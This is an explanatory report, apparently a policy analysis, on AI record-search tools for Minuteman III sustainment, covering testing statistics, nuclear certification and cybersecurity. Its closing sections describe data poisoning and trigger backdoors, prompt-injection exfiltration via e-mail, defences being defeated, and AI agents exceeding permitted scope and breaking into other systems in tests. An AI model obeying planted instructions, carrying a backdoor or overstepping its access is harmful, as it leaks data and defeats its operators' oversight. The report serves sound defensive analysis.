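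The cadets' result is encouraging but may not carry over to searching records. The cadets could see the aircraft and had formed their own view before the advice arrived. An engineer who asks which of 150 silos hold an overdue part has no answer of his own to compare with the tool's. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, a more useful finding for the Air Force. Telling maintainers how a tool performed in tests could therefore affect how far they rely on it, provided the results are reported honestly.

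Expertise and convenience also affect automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that found automation bias had used paid online workers with no stake in the result. But in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical specialists changed their judgement to follow AI advice in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those changes replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when correction took extra effort. A maintainer who must request a drawing from another office to check an answer will presumably check less often than one who sees the drawing on the same screen.

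Citations are the usual remedy for people accepting wrong AI answers, and they help a little. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. They accepted 78 percent of its wrong answers when it gave only the answer, 68 percent when it added clickable sources, and 83 percent when it added an explanation without sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the chatbot was wrong, those who opened a source ended with the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who did not.

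So most people who looked at the sources still kept the wrong answer, although the sources were generally accurate. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people could answer unaided, and an engineer who knows the equipment should do better. But a citation can also reassure people who never read it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even randomly chosen ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

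The citation may also be wrong. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) examines 761,495 citations from ten language models that search for sources before answering, and finds that 30.6 percent distort the source's content. Distortion could also occur in a closed archive of approved documents, though another of the study's measures, the share of citations to unsuitable sources, would matter less there. Citation quality varied mostly between companies, so the Air Force has reason to compare several suppliers' products on the same records.

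### Three failures that involved no AI

Bad record-keeping has caused serious trouble in the nuclear forces. In August 2006 a warehouse at Hill Air Force Base sent Taiwan four nose-cone assemblies for Minuteman missiles instead of the helicopter batteries it had ordered. The assemblies contained electrical fuzes for nuclear warheads but no nuclear material. The Air Force had moved them to Hill from F.E. Warren in 2005, and the warehouse kept these secret items among unclassified goods. Taiwan reported that it had received the wrong items, but American officials thought it meant the wrong batteries. They did not realize what had happened until March 2008, and stock checks before then had missed the loss.

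A linked database might have helped at two points. Warehouse staff could have scanned each box against the order, and software could have stopped the shipment if the boxes had the right labels. Later, if Taiwan's complaint included the markings on the assemblies, a search across all stock lists could have identified them in minutes. But a database would not have revealed the loss by itself, because it would have listed the assemblies as on the shelf until someone went to look.

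The second failure began at Minot on 29 August 2007, when airmen loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bound for Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The missiles were due for retirement, and all should have had their nuclear warheads removed, but six still had them. The bomber flew the next day, and no one discovered the mistake until about 36 hours after the loading. That October, the Air Force publicly reported that airmen had replaced the official schedule with an informal one and skipped required inspections. Staff at the munitions control centre had also not checked a database that would have shown which missiles were armed.

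The database therefore already held the information, and linking it to others would have added nothing. A compulsory check might have worked, with nobody able to move a missile until its serial number matched the movement order. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, removed the Air Force's civilian and military heads in June 2008 after an investigation of the Taiwan shipment found a long decline in the service's nuclear standards, which no database would have fixed.

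The third case is less dramatic but closer to the problem the Minuteman III office wants to fix. The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of B-52 Diminishing Manufacturing Sources and Material Shortages* (2023) examined parts that manufacturers no longer make or that are running short. The B-52 programme office had no complete list of the bomber's spare parts and no approved plan for managing such shortages. The auditors concluded that poor management of the problem had contributed to a lack of spares.

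Joined records would probably have helped here more than in the other two cases. Software could have compared drawings, purchase orders and repair logs, and flagged any part that crews had replaced but was missing from the list. A language model could have helped read the older documents. The result would still have been incomplete if a part appeared only on a drawing that nobody had scanned. The office would also have needed the missing plan, with people responsible for acting on it.

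### A data strategy and a set of chatbots

Air Force Materiel Command's autumn 2026 strategy addresses the causes of bad records more directly than a new search tool would. According to ExecutiveGov, it requires the command's data to be visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure. It also directs staff to rely on authoritative sources, which is close to naming systems of record. The plan starts with an inventory of data. Its second phase creates a data and AI governance board and assigns data roles across the command's centres. Solving the capacitor problem requires that kind of authority, because someone must be able to rule that two part numbers are not interchangeable.

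In its documents, the command also calls for measures of trustworthiness, though ExecutiveGov does not describe any. For Minuteman III, useful measures would include the share of links between part numbers that an engineer has approved, and the share of silos with no dated record for a given part. The Air Force could collect both before it buys any AI. The plan promotes approved AI platforms only in its fourth phase, after the organising and the training, which is a sensible order if the missile programme's timetable allows it.

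Many staff already have general chatbots. The Pentagon opened its AI platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 it added military versions of Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT, and by then more than 1.7 million people had used the platform, MeriTalk reported. All three chatbots are approved for controlled unclassified information (CUI), the class of data that the first phase of the Minuteman tool would use. According to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026), the Navy told its commands to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April, and the Pentagon intends the platform for document-heavy work, including logistics.

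That approval concerns how securely the service handles data, not whether its answers are correct. At the platform's launch, the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department) claimed that retrieval and links to Google Search greatly reduced the risk of invented answers, but it gave no figure. A web search also will not find controlled missile drawings. An official who spoke to Nextgov for *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for work with text, but one person's preference is a weak basis for choosing a tool to look up part numbers.

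ChatGPT Mil accepts files, so an engineer could upload a manual and ask questions about it, much as Ha and colleagues did with the Cessna manual. This could well save time with a single current document. However, it does not help match part numbers across 60 systems, and it could make the records more disordered, because each uploaded drawing is another copy outside the official system and does not change when engineers revise the original.

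The department offers free training in using the platform, which may make staff more careful but will not fully protect them from being misled by AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnosis than those who received sound suggestions, although consulting the chatbot was optional.

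The Air Force has also tried a narrower use of AI. According to DefenseScoop, the KC-46 tanker office uses AI to analyse documents for part of the aircraft's airworthiness evaluation and point out abnormalities to engineers, and is considering whether to combine the aircraft's manuals with its maintenance data. The missile programme could apply the same idea to part numbers. A language model would identify entries that may describe the same part and show the evidence, and an engineer would approve or reject each match. An ordinary database would then apply the engineer's decision to every later query. An engineer could still approve a wrong match, but the database would record who approved it and when, and correcting that entry would correct every list that depended on it.

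## Can the weapons, and the AI tools that assess them, be tested well enough?

To check whether the Minuteman III still works, the Air Force launches one, which uses up the missile. Warhead engineers have a harder problem, because the United States does not explode its warheads to test them. An AI tool that searches records can answer thousands of test questions in a day, but someone must know the right answers to grade them, and the tool may change after the test. The same formula gives a rough idea of how much evidence is enough in each case.

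### How many flights show that a missile is reliable

Suppose a missile works on a fraction R of its launches, and each launch is independent of the others. The chance that *n* launches all succeed is then R^*n*. Testers who want to show that reliability is at least R need enough launches that a worse missile would probably fail at least once. If they want confidence C, the chance that a missile with reliability R passes every test must be no more than 1 − C. This gives the number of successes in a row that they need:

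n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 90 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence, the formula gives 28.4 flights, which testers round up to 29. The table shows other reliability targets at the same confidence, assuming four flights a year.

| Reliability to be shown | Successes needed in a row | Years at four flights a year |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 29 | 7 |
| 95% | 59 | 15 |
| 99% | 299 | 75 |

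The rate of four flights a year is an assumption. GAO reports only that the programme makes "multiple" operational test flights each year, and Air Force launch announcements since 2017 suggest two to four in most years. At two a year, 29 flights would take more than 14 years.

The formula also assumes that no test flight fails. With one failure, testers would need 46 flights in total to show 90 percent reliability, and 473 to show 99 percent. The Air Force destroyed test missiles over the Pacific after faults in flight in July 2018 and November 2023.

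Nobody could realistically test the missile to the 99 percent standard. That would take 300 missiles, equal to three quarters of the 400 now deployed, and the last ones tested would be 75 years older than the first. Even a much shorter series mixes missiles of different ages. If engineers count only the past five years, they have 20 flights, and 20 successes show a reliability of about 86 percent. They could get a larger sample by including earlier flights, but those are weaker evidence of the missile's present condition.

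Flight tests are also slow to reveal a decline. If reliability fell from 95 to 85 percent, four flights a year would produce no failures in about half of all years. If the Air Force investigated whenever at least three of the 20 flights in a five-year period failed, it would catch the decline about 60 percent of the time. It would also investigate about 8 percent of the time when reliability was still 95 percent.

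Counting only successes and failures discards much of the information from a test flight. Instruments on the missile record how each part performed, and these recordings can reveal wear before anything fails, such as a valve that opened in time but more slowly than on earlier flights. Machine learning could help engineers find such trends across decades of recordings. But a few flights a year would still be a small sample, and the engineers would have to allow for parts that crews had replaced between flights.

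### Fewer flights and no plan beyond 2030

Global Strike Command officials told GAO that they depend on the test flights to judge how reliable and accurate the ageing missile is, and that the tests must continue until Sentinel replaces it. The Air Force also values the tests as a signal to allies of American resolve. But in March 2020 the Secretary of Defense granted a waiver that let the service fly fewer tests each year, to save parts for later ones. GAO does not give the old or new number of tests.

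The Minuteman III programme office now expects to need flight tests through 2045. Four tests a year from 2026 would use about 80 missiles. GAO found that, after the delays to Sentinel, the Air Force had no plan for continued testing, although a limited supply of parts threatens tests beyond 2030. Before the delays, officials had been considering ways to continue the tests past 2030. GAO recommended a plan that would set out how many of each part the tests need. The Air Force must also arrange support from its test range. In February 2026, GAO still listed the plan among its key recommendations.

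AI may be more immediately useful for tracking the supply of test parts than for predicting the missile's overall reliability, since a supply tool could estimate when each component needed for test flights will run out. Officials would still have to decide how to divide the remaining parts between tests and missiles on alert, because a part saved for a test in 2040 cannot be used in a missile today.

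Even a full set of flight tests would leave out some of the equipment that worries officials most. The Air Force takes a missile from an operational silo, removes its warheads and launches it from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, so the flight provides little information about the old capacitors and wiring in the original silo. The Air Force partly fills this gap with simulated launches, in which crews send launch commands to selected silos after maintainers have made sure the missiles cannot fire. The service can repeat these tests without using up missiles, so they are a better source of data for a model of ground equipment.

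### Checking warheads without exploding them

The United States conducted its last nuclear explosive test in September 1992. Since then it has relied on experiments, computer simulation and surveillance, which is the regular inspection and testing of warheads taken from the stockpile. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) runs this work and depends on three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear parts, and Sandia engineers most of the non-nuclear parts.

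Surveillance begins at the Pantex plant in Texas, where technicians take apart a sample of warheads and look for corrosion, cracks and changes in the explosives. Engineers test components such as detonators and batteries, destroying some of them. They also rebuild some warheads with instruments in place of nuclear material and fly them on missiles, so a Minuteman III test can provide evidence about the warhead as well as the missile. Scientists then put the measurements into simulations that they have compared with results from more than 1,000 past US nuclear tests. Each year the laboratory directors report on the condition of the warheads and on whether an explosive test is necessary.

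For much of the stockpile's history, the laboratories sampled about 11 warheads of each type a year, a number based on the success-run formula. If 10 percent of warheads have a defect, a sample of 22 has a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them, so 11 a year would probably reveal the defect within two years. For the same chance of finding a defect in 1 percent of warheads, the laboratories would need a sample of about 230, which would take 21 years to collect. Small random samples are therefore much better at finding common ageing problems than rare manufacturing faults.

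Machine learning could help at several stages of this work. A model trained on X-ray images of sound components could flag unusual components for an inspector to examine. Another could use measurements of many samples to estimate how a material changes with age. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo on AI risk discussed earlier, the NNSA is increasingly using AI in warhead simulations. One example is a digital twin, a computer model that analysts use to study how an existing weapon ages and performs. The memo gives no error rate for any of these uses.

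A third kind of model, called a surrogate, saves computing time. A detailed physics simulation may take days, so scientists train a neural network to reproduce the results of many runs with different inputs. The network can then estimate the outcome of a new case in a fraction of a second, which lets scientists examine thousands of small variations, such as slightly different crack sizes. But if the simulation leaves out an effect of ageing, the surrogate will too, and testing the surrogate against the simulation cannot reveal the omission.

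The laboratories also have general language models. In January 2025 OpenAI and Los Alamos announced that one of the company's reasoning models would run on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for researchers at all three weapons laboratories. Such a model could help them search old reports or write code, but the announcement is not evidence that it improves judgements about warheads.

### Whether a model can replace a missing test

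Nuclear weapons engineers have used models in place of explosive tests for more than three decades, so rejecting machine learning merely because it relies on calculation would be inconsistent. Either kind of calculation should be judged by how much real evidence supports it and whether the case in question lies within the range of that evidence.

One way to combine a model with flight tests is to count existing knowledge as imagined successful flights. Suppose engineers judge that component tests and simulations are as informative as 20 successful flights. Nine real successes would bring the total to 29, enough to show 90 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence. But if the earlier evidence was equivalent to only five flights, the total would be 14 and the confidence would drop to 77 percent. The nine real flights could not establish 90 percent reliability on their own, since a missile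 with only 85 percent reliability would pass all nine nearly a quarter of the time.

A model can reduce the number of tests, but someone must first judge whether it is reliable enough. That judgement is easier to defend when researchers can compare many predictions with results. In *Science* in August 2025, for example, fusion researchers at Lawrence Livermore described their forecast for a laser experiment in December 2022. They had combined simulations, a neural network and data from earlier experiments to estimate the chance of fusion ignition at more than 70 percent, and the experiment achieved ignition.

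This was an impressive forecast of something no laboratory had deliberately achieved before, but one success is weak evidence that the stated probability was accurate. The result favours a 70 percent forecast over a 50 percent one by only 1.4 to 1. Livermore could keep testing its forecasts by firing the laser, whereas warhead scientists have no new explosive tests to check theirs.

Physical experiments can sometimes provide data on ageing that a model lacks. Scientists have mixed a more radioactive form of plutonium into weapons plutonium so that radiation damage builds up many times faster. After a few years, they can measure material with decades' worth of damage. Damage that builds up quickly may not behave exactly like damage that builds up slowly, but the measurements can still be used to check a forecast for an 80-year-old part.

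The case for using AI to choose which warheads to test is stronger. In a hypothetical stockpile of 400 warheads, 20 are faulty, all from the same production batch of 80. A random sample of 11 has about a 44 percent chance of including a faulty one. If a model correctly identifies the batch and engineers take all 11 from it, the chance rises to 97 percent.

If the model identifies the wrong batch, engineers who test only that batch will find nothing and may conclude that the stockpile is sound. A safer plan would take six warheads from the suspect batch and five at random from the whole stockpile. It would have about an 87 percent chance of finding the fault if the model was right, and 23 percent if it was wrong. The random samples slightly reduce the chance of finding the fault when the model is right, but they help engineers discover when it is wrong. The same mix of targeted and random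 samples would suit inspections of electrical equipment in the silos.

### Testing the AI tool itself

The formula also applies to a tool that answers questions about records. To show at 95 percent confidence that it is wrong less than once in 1,000 answers, testers need 2,995 correct answers in a row. If the tool makes one mistake, they need about 4,740 questions in total, with no other mistakes. Showing an error rate below one in 10,000 would take nearly 30,000 correct answers in a row.

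At 17 seconds each, the speed of the aircraft-manual tool described earlier, answering 2,995 questions would take about 14 hours. Most of the work is in establishing the right answers. If an engineer needed 15 minutes to do so for each question, the set would take about 750 hours, or nearly 19 working weeks for one person. A programme that may last until 2050 could afford that, and it would cost far less than a test missile.

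Testers would also have to agree on what counts as an error. A tool that replies "no record found" to every difficult question could pass without giving a wrong answer and still be nearly useless. Testers should therefore count such replies separately and check whether a record existed. They should also allow fewer serious mistakes, such as naming the wrong replacement for a safety device, than minor ones, such as giving the wrong page number.

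The test questions must resemble those that staff will ask. Suppose a tool errs on 0.02 percent of easy questions and 2 percent of hard ones. If only 2 percent of the test questions are hard, the tool will err about once in 1,700 answers and may well pass. If 20 percent of questions in daily use are hard, it will err about once in 240. Testing hard questions as a separate group would reveal the higher error rate. For Minuteman III, that group might include questions about diagrams, replaced parts and silos with missing records.

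The 2,995 questions must also be reasonably independent. A thousand questions about one well-kept drawing give little more information than a handful. In the capacitor example from the previous section, one wrong link between part numbers corrupted the answer for every silo. A test would miss that fault if none of its questions relied on the link, and would count it 150 times if it asked about the link in each silo. Testers should therefore draw questions from many parts, bases and periods, and also test the links directly.

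Some of the right answers needed to test an AI tool may already exist. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), an instruction last changed in March 2026, requires units to survey their nuclear-certified support equipment every year and check that each item's data plate is readable and matches the official list. Those surveys could supply thousands of identifications that a person has compared with the actual object, which is better evidence than another database entry. They would cover hoists, vehicles and test sets more fully than parts inside the missile.

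### When the model changes after the test

An AI company may replace the model behind a tool, or a contractor may change the tool's search instructions. Either change can make earlier test results a poor guide to later answers. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. Accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84 to 51 percent. The experiment shows that a newer version can be worse at a particular task, although the models are now old and the task has little to do with maintaining missiles.

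An update can also change which questions the tool gets right without changing its average score, for example by correcting 1 percent of answers and spoiling another 1 percent. Maintainers who had learned which questions the tool handled well might then trust it on some that it now gets wrong.

Repeating the whole test after every update would be slow. Monthly updates would require about 36,000 answers a year, although testers could reuse many of the questions. A faster method is to give the old and new versions the same questions and examine only the answers that differ. If the old version got all 2,995 right and the new one agrees on all but 40, engineers need to check only those 40. This is regression testing, which means repeating tests after a change to see whether it broke anything that used to work.

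A reused test gradually loses its value because developers may adjust the tool until it passes those questions, so testers need some new ones each time. If the tool answered 300 new questions without an error, that would show only that its error rate was below about 1 percent.

The simplest protection is to keep the model fixed and let the Air Force decide when to replace it. A contract could require the supplier to keep the tested version available for a set period and give notice of any change. However, the Air Force would also have to wait for improvements and corrections to known faults. The model's answers could still change, because crews add new records every day, so testers would have to repeat a smaller set of questions regularly and after any large import of data.

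### What nuclear certification requires of software

Nuclear certification is the formal approval that equipment, software or procedures need before the Air Force may use them with nuclear weapons. It is meant to protect nuclear surety, which rests on four Pentagon standards. These require positive measures to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, prevent deliberate arming or launch without proper authority, prevent inadvertent arming or launch, and keep the weapons secure.

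Certification has two main parts. Design certification covers whether an item is compatible with the weapon, meets safety criteria, and has approved safety rules and technical instructions. Operational certification covers the people and units that will use it. Some items need only some of these checks. The Air Force records approved equipment and software in the Master Nuclear Certification List, which is the only authoritative source for their certification status.

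The process starts when the programme manager thinks that a new item may need certification, or may affect something already certified. The programme office then prepares a Nuclear Certification Impact Statement and sends it to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center at least 45 days before asking companies for formal proposals. Specialists there and at the Air Force Safety Center review the statement. They either issue a "No Impact" letter, which ends the process, or set out what the office must do to obtain certification.

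The current rules can be read in two ways when applied to a maintenance data tool. The broad reading rests on the U.S. Air Force instruction, which requires certification of software that helps to "handle, maintain, or operate" nuclear weapons or nuclear weapon systems. Its definition of certified support equipment also includes test equipment and "related computer program software". A tool that helps crews maintain Minuteman III could fall within that language.

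The narrow reading comes from a U.S. Air Force manual, *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended 2022). It covers software that handles data used to target, arm, launch, release or make safe a weapon, or to authorise or monitor its use. It also covers certain facility controls, software that tests important components, and any software that interfaces with these. A program that only searches copies of drawings and repair logs does none of these things.

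The narrow reading seems more likely for the first phase of the tool the Air Force asked about in July. The manual deals specifically with software, and the Safety Center decides which of the manual's requirements apply. The table shows how the answer could change with the tool's connections and duties. These are interpretations of the published rules, not Air Force decisions.

| What the tool does | Probable position under the rules |
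|---|---|
| Finds drawings and repair records for an engineer | Outside the software criteria |
| Forecasts wear from copied records | Outside, if engineers make the decisions and other tests confirm a part's condition |
| Exchanges data directly with software that tests important components | Inside, because of the interface |
| Determines whether a critical component works before crews install it | Inside, with independent checking |
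| Runs on equipment installed in a silo | Part of the missile system and its certification |

The second row is the least certain. The Air Force wants its tool to offer "assessment", and an assessment that a part is healthy could gradually replace a test of that part. The software would then be doing a job the manual covers, even if its code had not changed. Adding AI to existing equipment could also make it unclear whether the manual applies. Under another U.S. Air Force manual, some ordinary equipment counts as already certified if nobody has modified it, but the Safety Center must approve changes that could affect the equipment's software.

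The certification instruction also refers programme managers to an outdated instruction for guidance on what needs certification. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) replaced that older document, and the service moved its list of exempt items to the design manuals. The software rules may change as well. According to Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), the Air Force was rewriting the manual in June 2025 and expected to publish the new edition later that year. In July 2026 the Air Force's publications site still carried the older edition.

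### Why a language model would struggle to pass

If a tool fell under the strictest software criteria, a current language model would probably fail them. The U.S. Air Force manual requires source code that independent reviewers can easily understand and audit. Developers may use commercial software only if its source code is available and they have reviewed it fully. The leading commercial models are closed, and even an open model consists mostly of billions of numbers that no reviewer can read as instructions. The manual counts data files that affect a weapon system's actions as software, so a developer could not easily argue that only the program around the model needs review.

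The rules on software changes would also cause problems. The programme office may field only the certified version, and reviewers may compare it bit for bit with the version they checked. Software must not be able to alter its own instructions, and moving software to a different processor can require another review. A frozen model could meet some of these requirements, but one that kept learning in service, or that its supplier updated without notice, could not.

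These rules suit small programs with a few exactly defined functions, such as sending a command that makes a weapon safe. Applying all of them to a search tool would in effect prohibit language models, with little gain in safety if the tool only finds documents. The manual makes a similar distinction for continuous delivery, which means releasing frequent updates with mostly automated testing. It forbids this for software that can affect critical weapon signals. For other software, it may be acceptable if an independent organisation confirms that the updates cannot affect the critical part and regression tests run automatically with every release.

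An AI tool that the criteria don't cover would still benefit from some of their methods. For its more demanding reviews, the manual requires testers who are managerially, financially and technically independent of the developer. They must use data that accurately represent operational use, and must not share their test plans with the developer. The developer may not hire former testers for the same programme for at least three years. Using independent testers and keeping their questions hidden would make it much harder for a contractor to tune an AI tool to its test.

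Certification also limits what maintainers may do with the tool's answers. The Air Force's approved instructions, called technical orders, are part of design certification. The programme's chief engineer or a delegate must approve any update to them that could affect the certification. A language model's summary of a procedure has no such approval. If the summary left out the first step, as the tool did with the aircraft antenna, a crew following it would be working outside the approved instructions. The tool should therefore take maintainers to the current technical order and leave the procedure in its original words.

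The Master Nuclear Certification List needs similar care. The Air Force updates it on the last working day of each month, but can also change it at any time and can restrict a single item by its serial number. Suppose a tool copies the list on the first of the month and the Air Force restricts a damaged hoist on the tenth. For nearly three weeks, the tool could show the hoist as approved and cite a genuine but outdated entry. Checking the current list directly would prevent that error without any AI.

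The Minuteman III office could settle whether its tool is covered by submitting an impact statement before it issues a formal solicitation. Because the programme manager decides whether a statement is needed, an office that regards its tool as ordinary office software might never submit one. A "No Impact" letter for the first phase should precisely describe the tool's data sources, connections and permitted uses. Otherwise the office might rely on the same letter after the tool had been given secret data or begun to judge the condition of parts.

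## Does linking maintenance data make nuclear forces easier to attack?

An intruder who broke into one of the Minuteman III programme's 60 or so data systems today would struggle to answer most questions, as its engineers do, because the information is spread over several places. Some security specialists would see this as a form of protection. But scattered systems are also hard to defend. Each needs its own updates, passwords and logs, and a theft of data from an office hard drive may never be discovered. With a single hub, a security team can install fixes, control access and record every search in one place, but a thief also has only one place to break into.

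As an invented example, suppose maintenance records are spread across 60 systems, each with an independent 2 percent chance of a break-in each year. Intruders would have about a 70 percent chance of getting into at least one system in a year, but only a 1 in 125,000 chance of getting into three particular ones. A single hub with the same 2 percent risk would be broken into much less often, but each break-in would expose all the records. The average loss would be the same in both cases, about 1.2 systems' worth of records a year. Better security could cut the hub's risk to 0.5 percent and its average loss to 0.3 systems' worth, but the chance of losing the records from those three systems together would still be 1 in 200. Whether the hub is safer therefore depends largely on how much more the records reveal together than separately.

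The example assumes that the hub replaces the old systems. If it only copies their data and they stay in use, the hub is a sixty-first target. It also assumes that break-ins are independent, but a flaw in a widely used program can expose many systems at once.

In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-management software. The attack hit hundreds of organisations, including NNSA, the US nuclear warhead agency. Microsoft said three Chinese groups had been exploiting the flaws since 7 July (Salem, 2025, *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*). A person familiar with the matter said no sensitive or classified information was known to have been lost (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack*).

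Intruders also got into the Kansas City plant that makes about 80 percent of the non-nuclear parts in the stockpile, according to a CSO Online report summarised in Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws*. That summary dates the intrusion to August, but ExecutiveBiz's *Foreign Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws to Breach US Nuclear Weapons Plant* puts the exploitation on 18 July, a day before Microsoft issued its fixes. On 18 July the plant had no fix to install, whereas an August break-in would mean it had left a known hole open for weeks, the kind of lapse that central management should prevent.

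Quartz reported that the attack affected only organisations that ran SharePoint on their own servers, not customers of Microsoft's cloud service. The Energy Department, NNSA's parent, attributed the limited damage partly to its wide use of that service, according to *Microsoft SharePoint vulnerability impacts U.S. nuclear agency systems* (2025). This is useful evidence for central systems, although it comes from the department that was breached. In 2023, however, a China-based group used a stolen Microsoft key to read cloud e-mail at 22 organisations, including the State Department.

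### Theft of combined records

Linked maintenance records could reveal much more than each record does alone. For example, a work order may show that a crew visited a certain silo on Tuesday, a stock record may show that a power supply left the warehouse, and a test log may contain one low reading. Someone who joins these records by silo and date could work out that a missile is off alert, why, and roughly how long the repair will take. The same search across the whole force could show which part is failing widely and how many spares remain.

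CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan more precise physical damage. CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, wrote the guidance with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and run physical equipment. According to the guidance, engineering records such as schematics and equipment inventories stay valuable to an adversary for a long time, while measurements such as voltage and pressure can reveal what an organisation is doing at a given moment.

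A list of missiles off alert would be out of date within days, and an adversary who learned that 10 of 400 missiles were off alert would still face the other 390. But a weakness in a part that every silo uses could last for years if nobody makes a replacement, and a foreign intelligence service that learned of it would know which small supplier to watch. Records about ageing parts may therefore need more protection than records of the force's daily status.

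There appears to be no public report of anyone stealing linked maintenance records from a nuclear force. The closest cases involve only separate pieces of information. The Record reported that a 2021 ransomware attack on Sol Oriens, a small research subcontractor, led to the public posting of invoices for NNSA contracts and descriptions of research projects. The Pentagon classified GAO's table of Minuteman III sustainment risks, which suggests that officials consider such a summary more sensitive than many of the records behind it.

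People with legitimate accounts can also see information they should not. In August 2025 Honeywell Federal Manufacturing and Technologies, which runs the Kansas City plant, reached a settlement over the disclosure of classified information to staff without the proper clearance or a need to know it, according to the Department of Energy's *Settlement Agreement, Honeywell Federal Manufacturing and Technologies, LLC* (2025). Careless access rules at a hub could lead to the same mistake on a larger scale, though a well-run hub would at least record who opened what.

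The Air Force could reduce the risk by leaving some records out of the hub, since many of the 60 systems presumably hold duplicates that no engineer needs. It could also let only a small group of users ask questions about the whole force. Other users could still ask about one silo at a time and assemble the list by hand, so security staff would need to look for such patterns in the search logs.

### Data poisoning

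Data poisoning means planting false or harmful material in the data an AI system learns from or uses to answer. Researchers have shown that it can be cheap. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with American and allied agencies, cites 2023 research in which it would have cost about $1,000, and in one case only $60, to control enough of a large public data set to poison it. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make a language model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About the same number worked on the largest and smallest models tested, although the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much text. All the models were small by commercial standards, and gibberish is easier to notice than an error such as a wrong part number.

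The records a tool searches are a more direct target than the text its model learned from. In *PoisonedRAG* (2025), Wei Zou and colleagues added five false texts per question to collections of millions of texts, and the language models then gave the researchers' chosen answer about 90 percent of the time. The Air Force's archive is closed, so an outsider would first need a way to add records. But many maintainers and suppliers add records as part of their jobs, and an attacker might recruit one or steal a password.

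A few false records can matter because failures are rare. In the earlier example, a component fails in six of 400 silos each year. Relabelling three of those failures as planned replacements would halve the estimated failure rate, and the programme might buy too few spares. Innocent mistakes can have the same effect, but a deliberate falsehood is harder to catch because its author can choose an entry that looks ordinary.

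The NSA suggests that a slow decline in a model's accuracy probably comes from changing conditions, whereas an abrupt change more likely indicates an attack. This is only a rough guide for missile parts, because a bad production batch can fail abruptly without any sabotage, and a patient intruder could change the records slowly. A better check is to compare records from sources that one person could not easily alter together. For example, if the warehouse issued six replacements for failed parts but the repair log lists three failures, someone should find out why.

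Planted data can also corrupt an ordinary database, but an AI summary makes the problem worse by hiding strange entries that an engineer might have noticed.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives the user's question and the records found by the search as one stream of text, and nothing in its design reliably separates instructions from information. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by hiding text in a document or message that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. A drawing from 1968 is unlikely to contain such text, but a new data sheet or e-mail from a supplier could.

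In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed that a single e-mail could have caused Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant, to send internal data to an outsider without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. Defences have improved, but researchers still often get past them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. They adapted their methods to each defence and defeated most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

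The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes input filtering as only a partial remedy. The directorate wrote this guidance with CISA, NSA and the Canadian, New Zealand and British cybersecurity agencies. In one of its scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs updates to clear the firewall logs as well. The agent complies because it has permission to delete the logs, even though the insider does not. Security engineers call such a program a "confused deputy" because it uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

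The damage therefore depends mainly on what the agent can reach and do. If it can only show records to an engineer already allowed to see them, a hidden instruction might produce a false answer or conceal a true one. If it can also send e-mail, change work orders or search files the engineer is not allowed to open, the same instruction could cause a leak or alter the records. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had exceeded their permitted scope in tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Written instructions alone therefore cannot be relied on to confine an agent with access to many databases, even when no attacker is involved.

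The design of the software around the model can provide some protection. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built a system called CaMeL, which uses the user's request to set the steps of a task before it reads any untrusted text. That text can supply information but cannot add steps. In their 2025 tests, the protected system completed 77 percent of tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected one. That loss seems acceptable for a records tool, although a false fact in a document can still produce a false answer.

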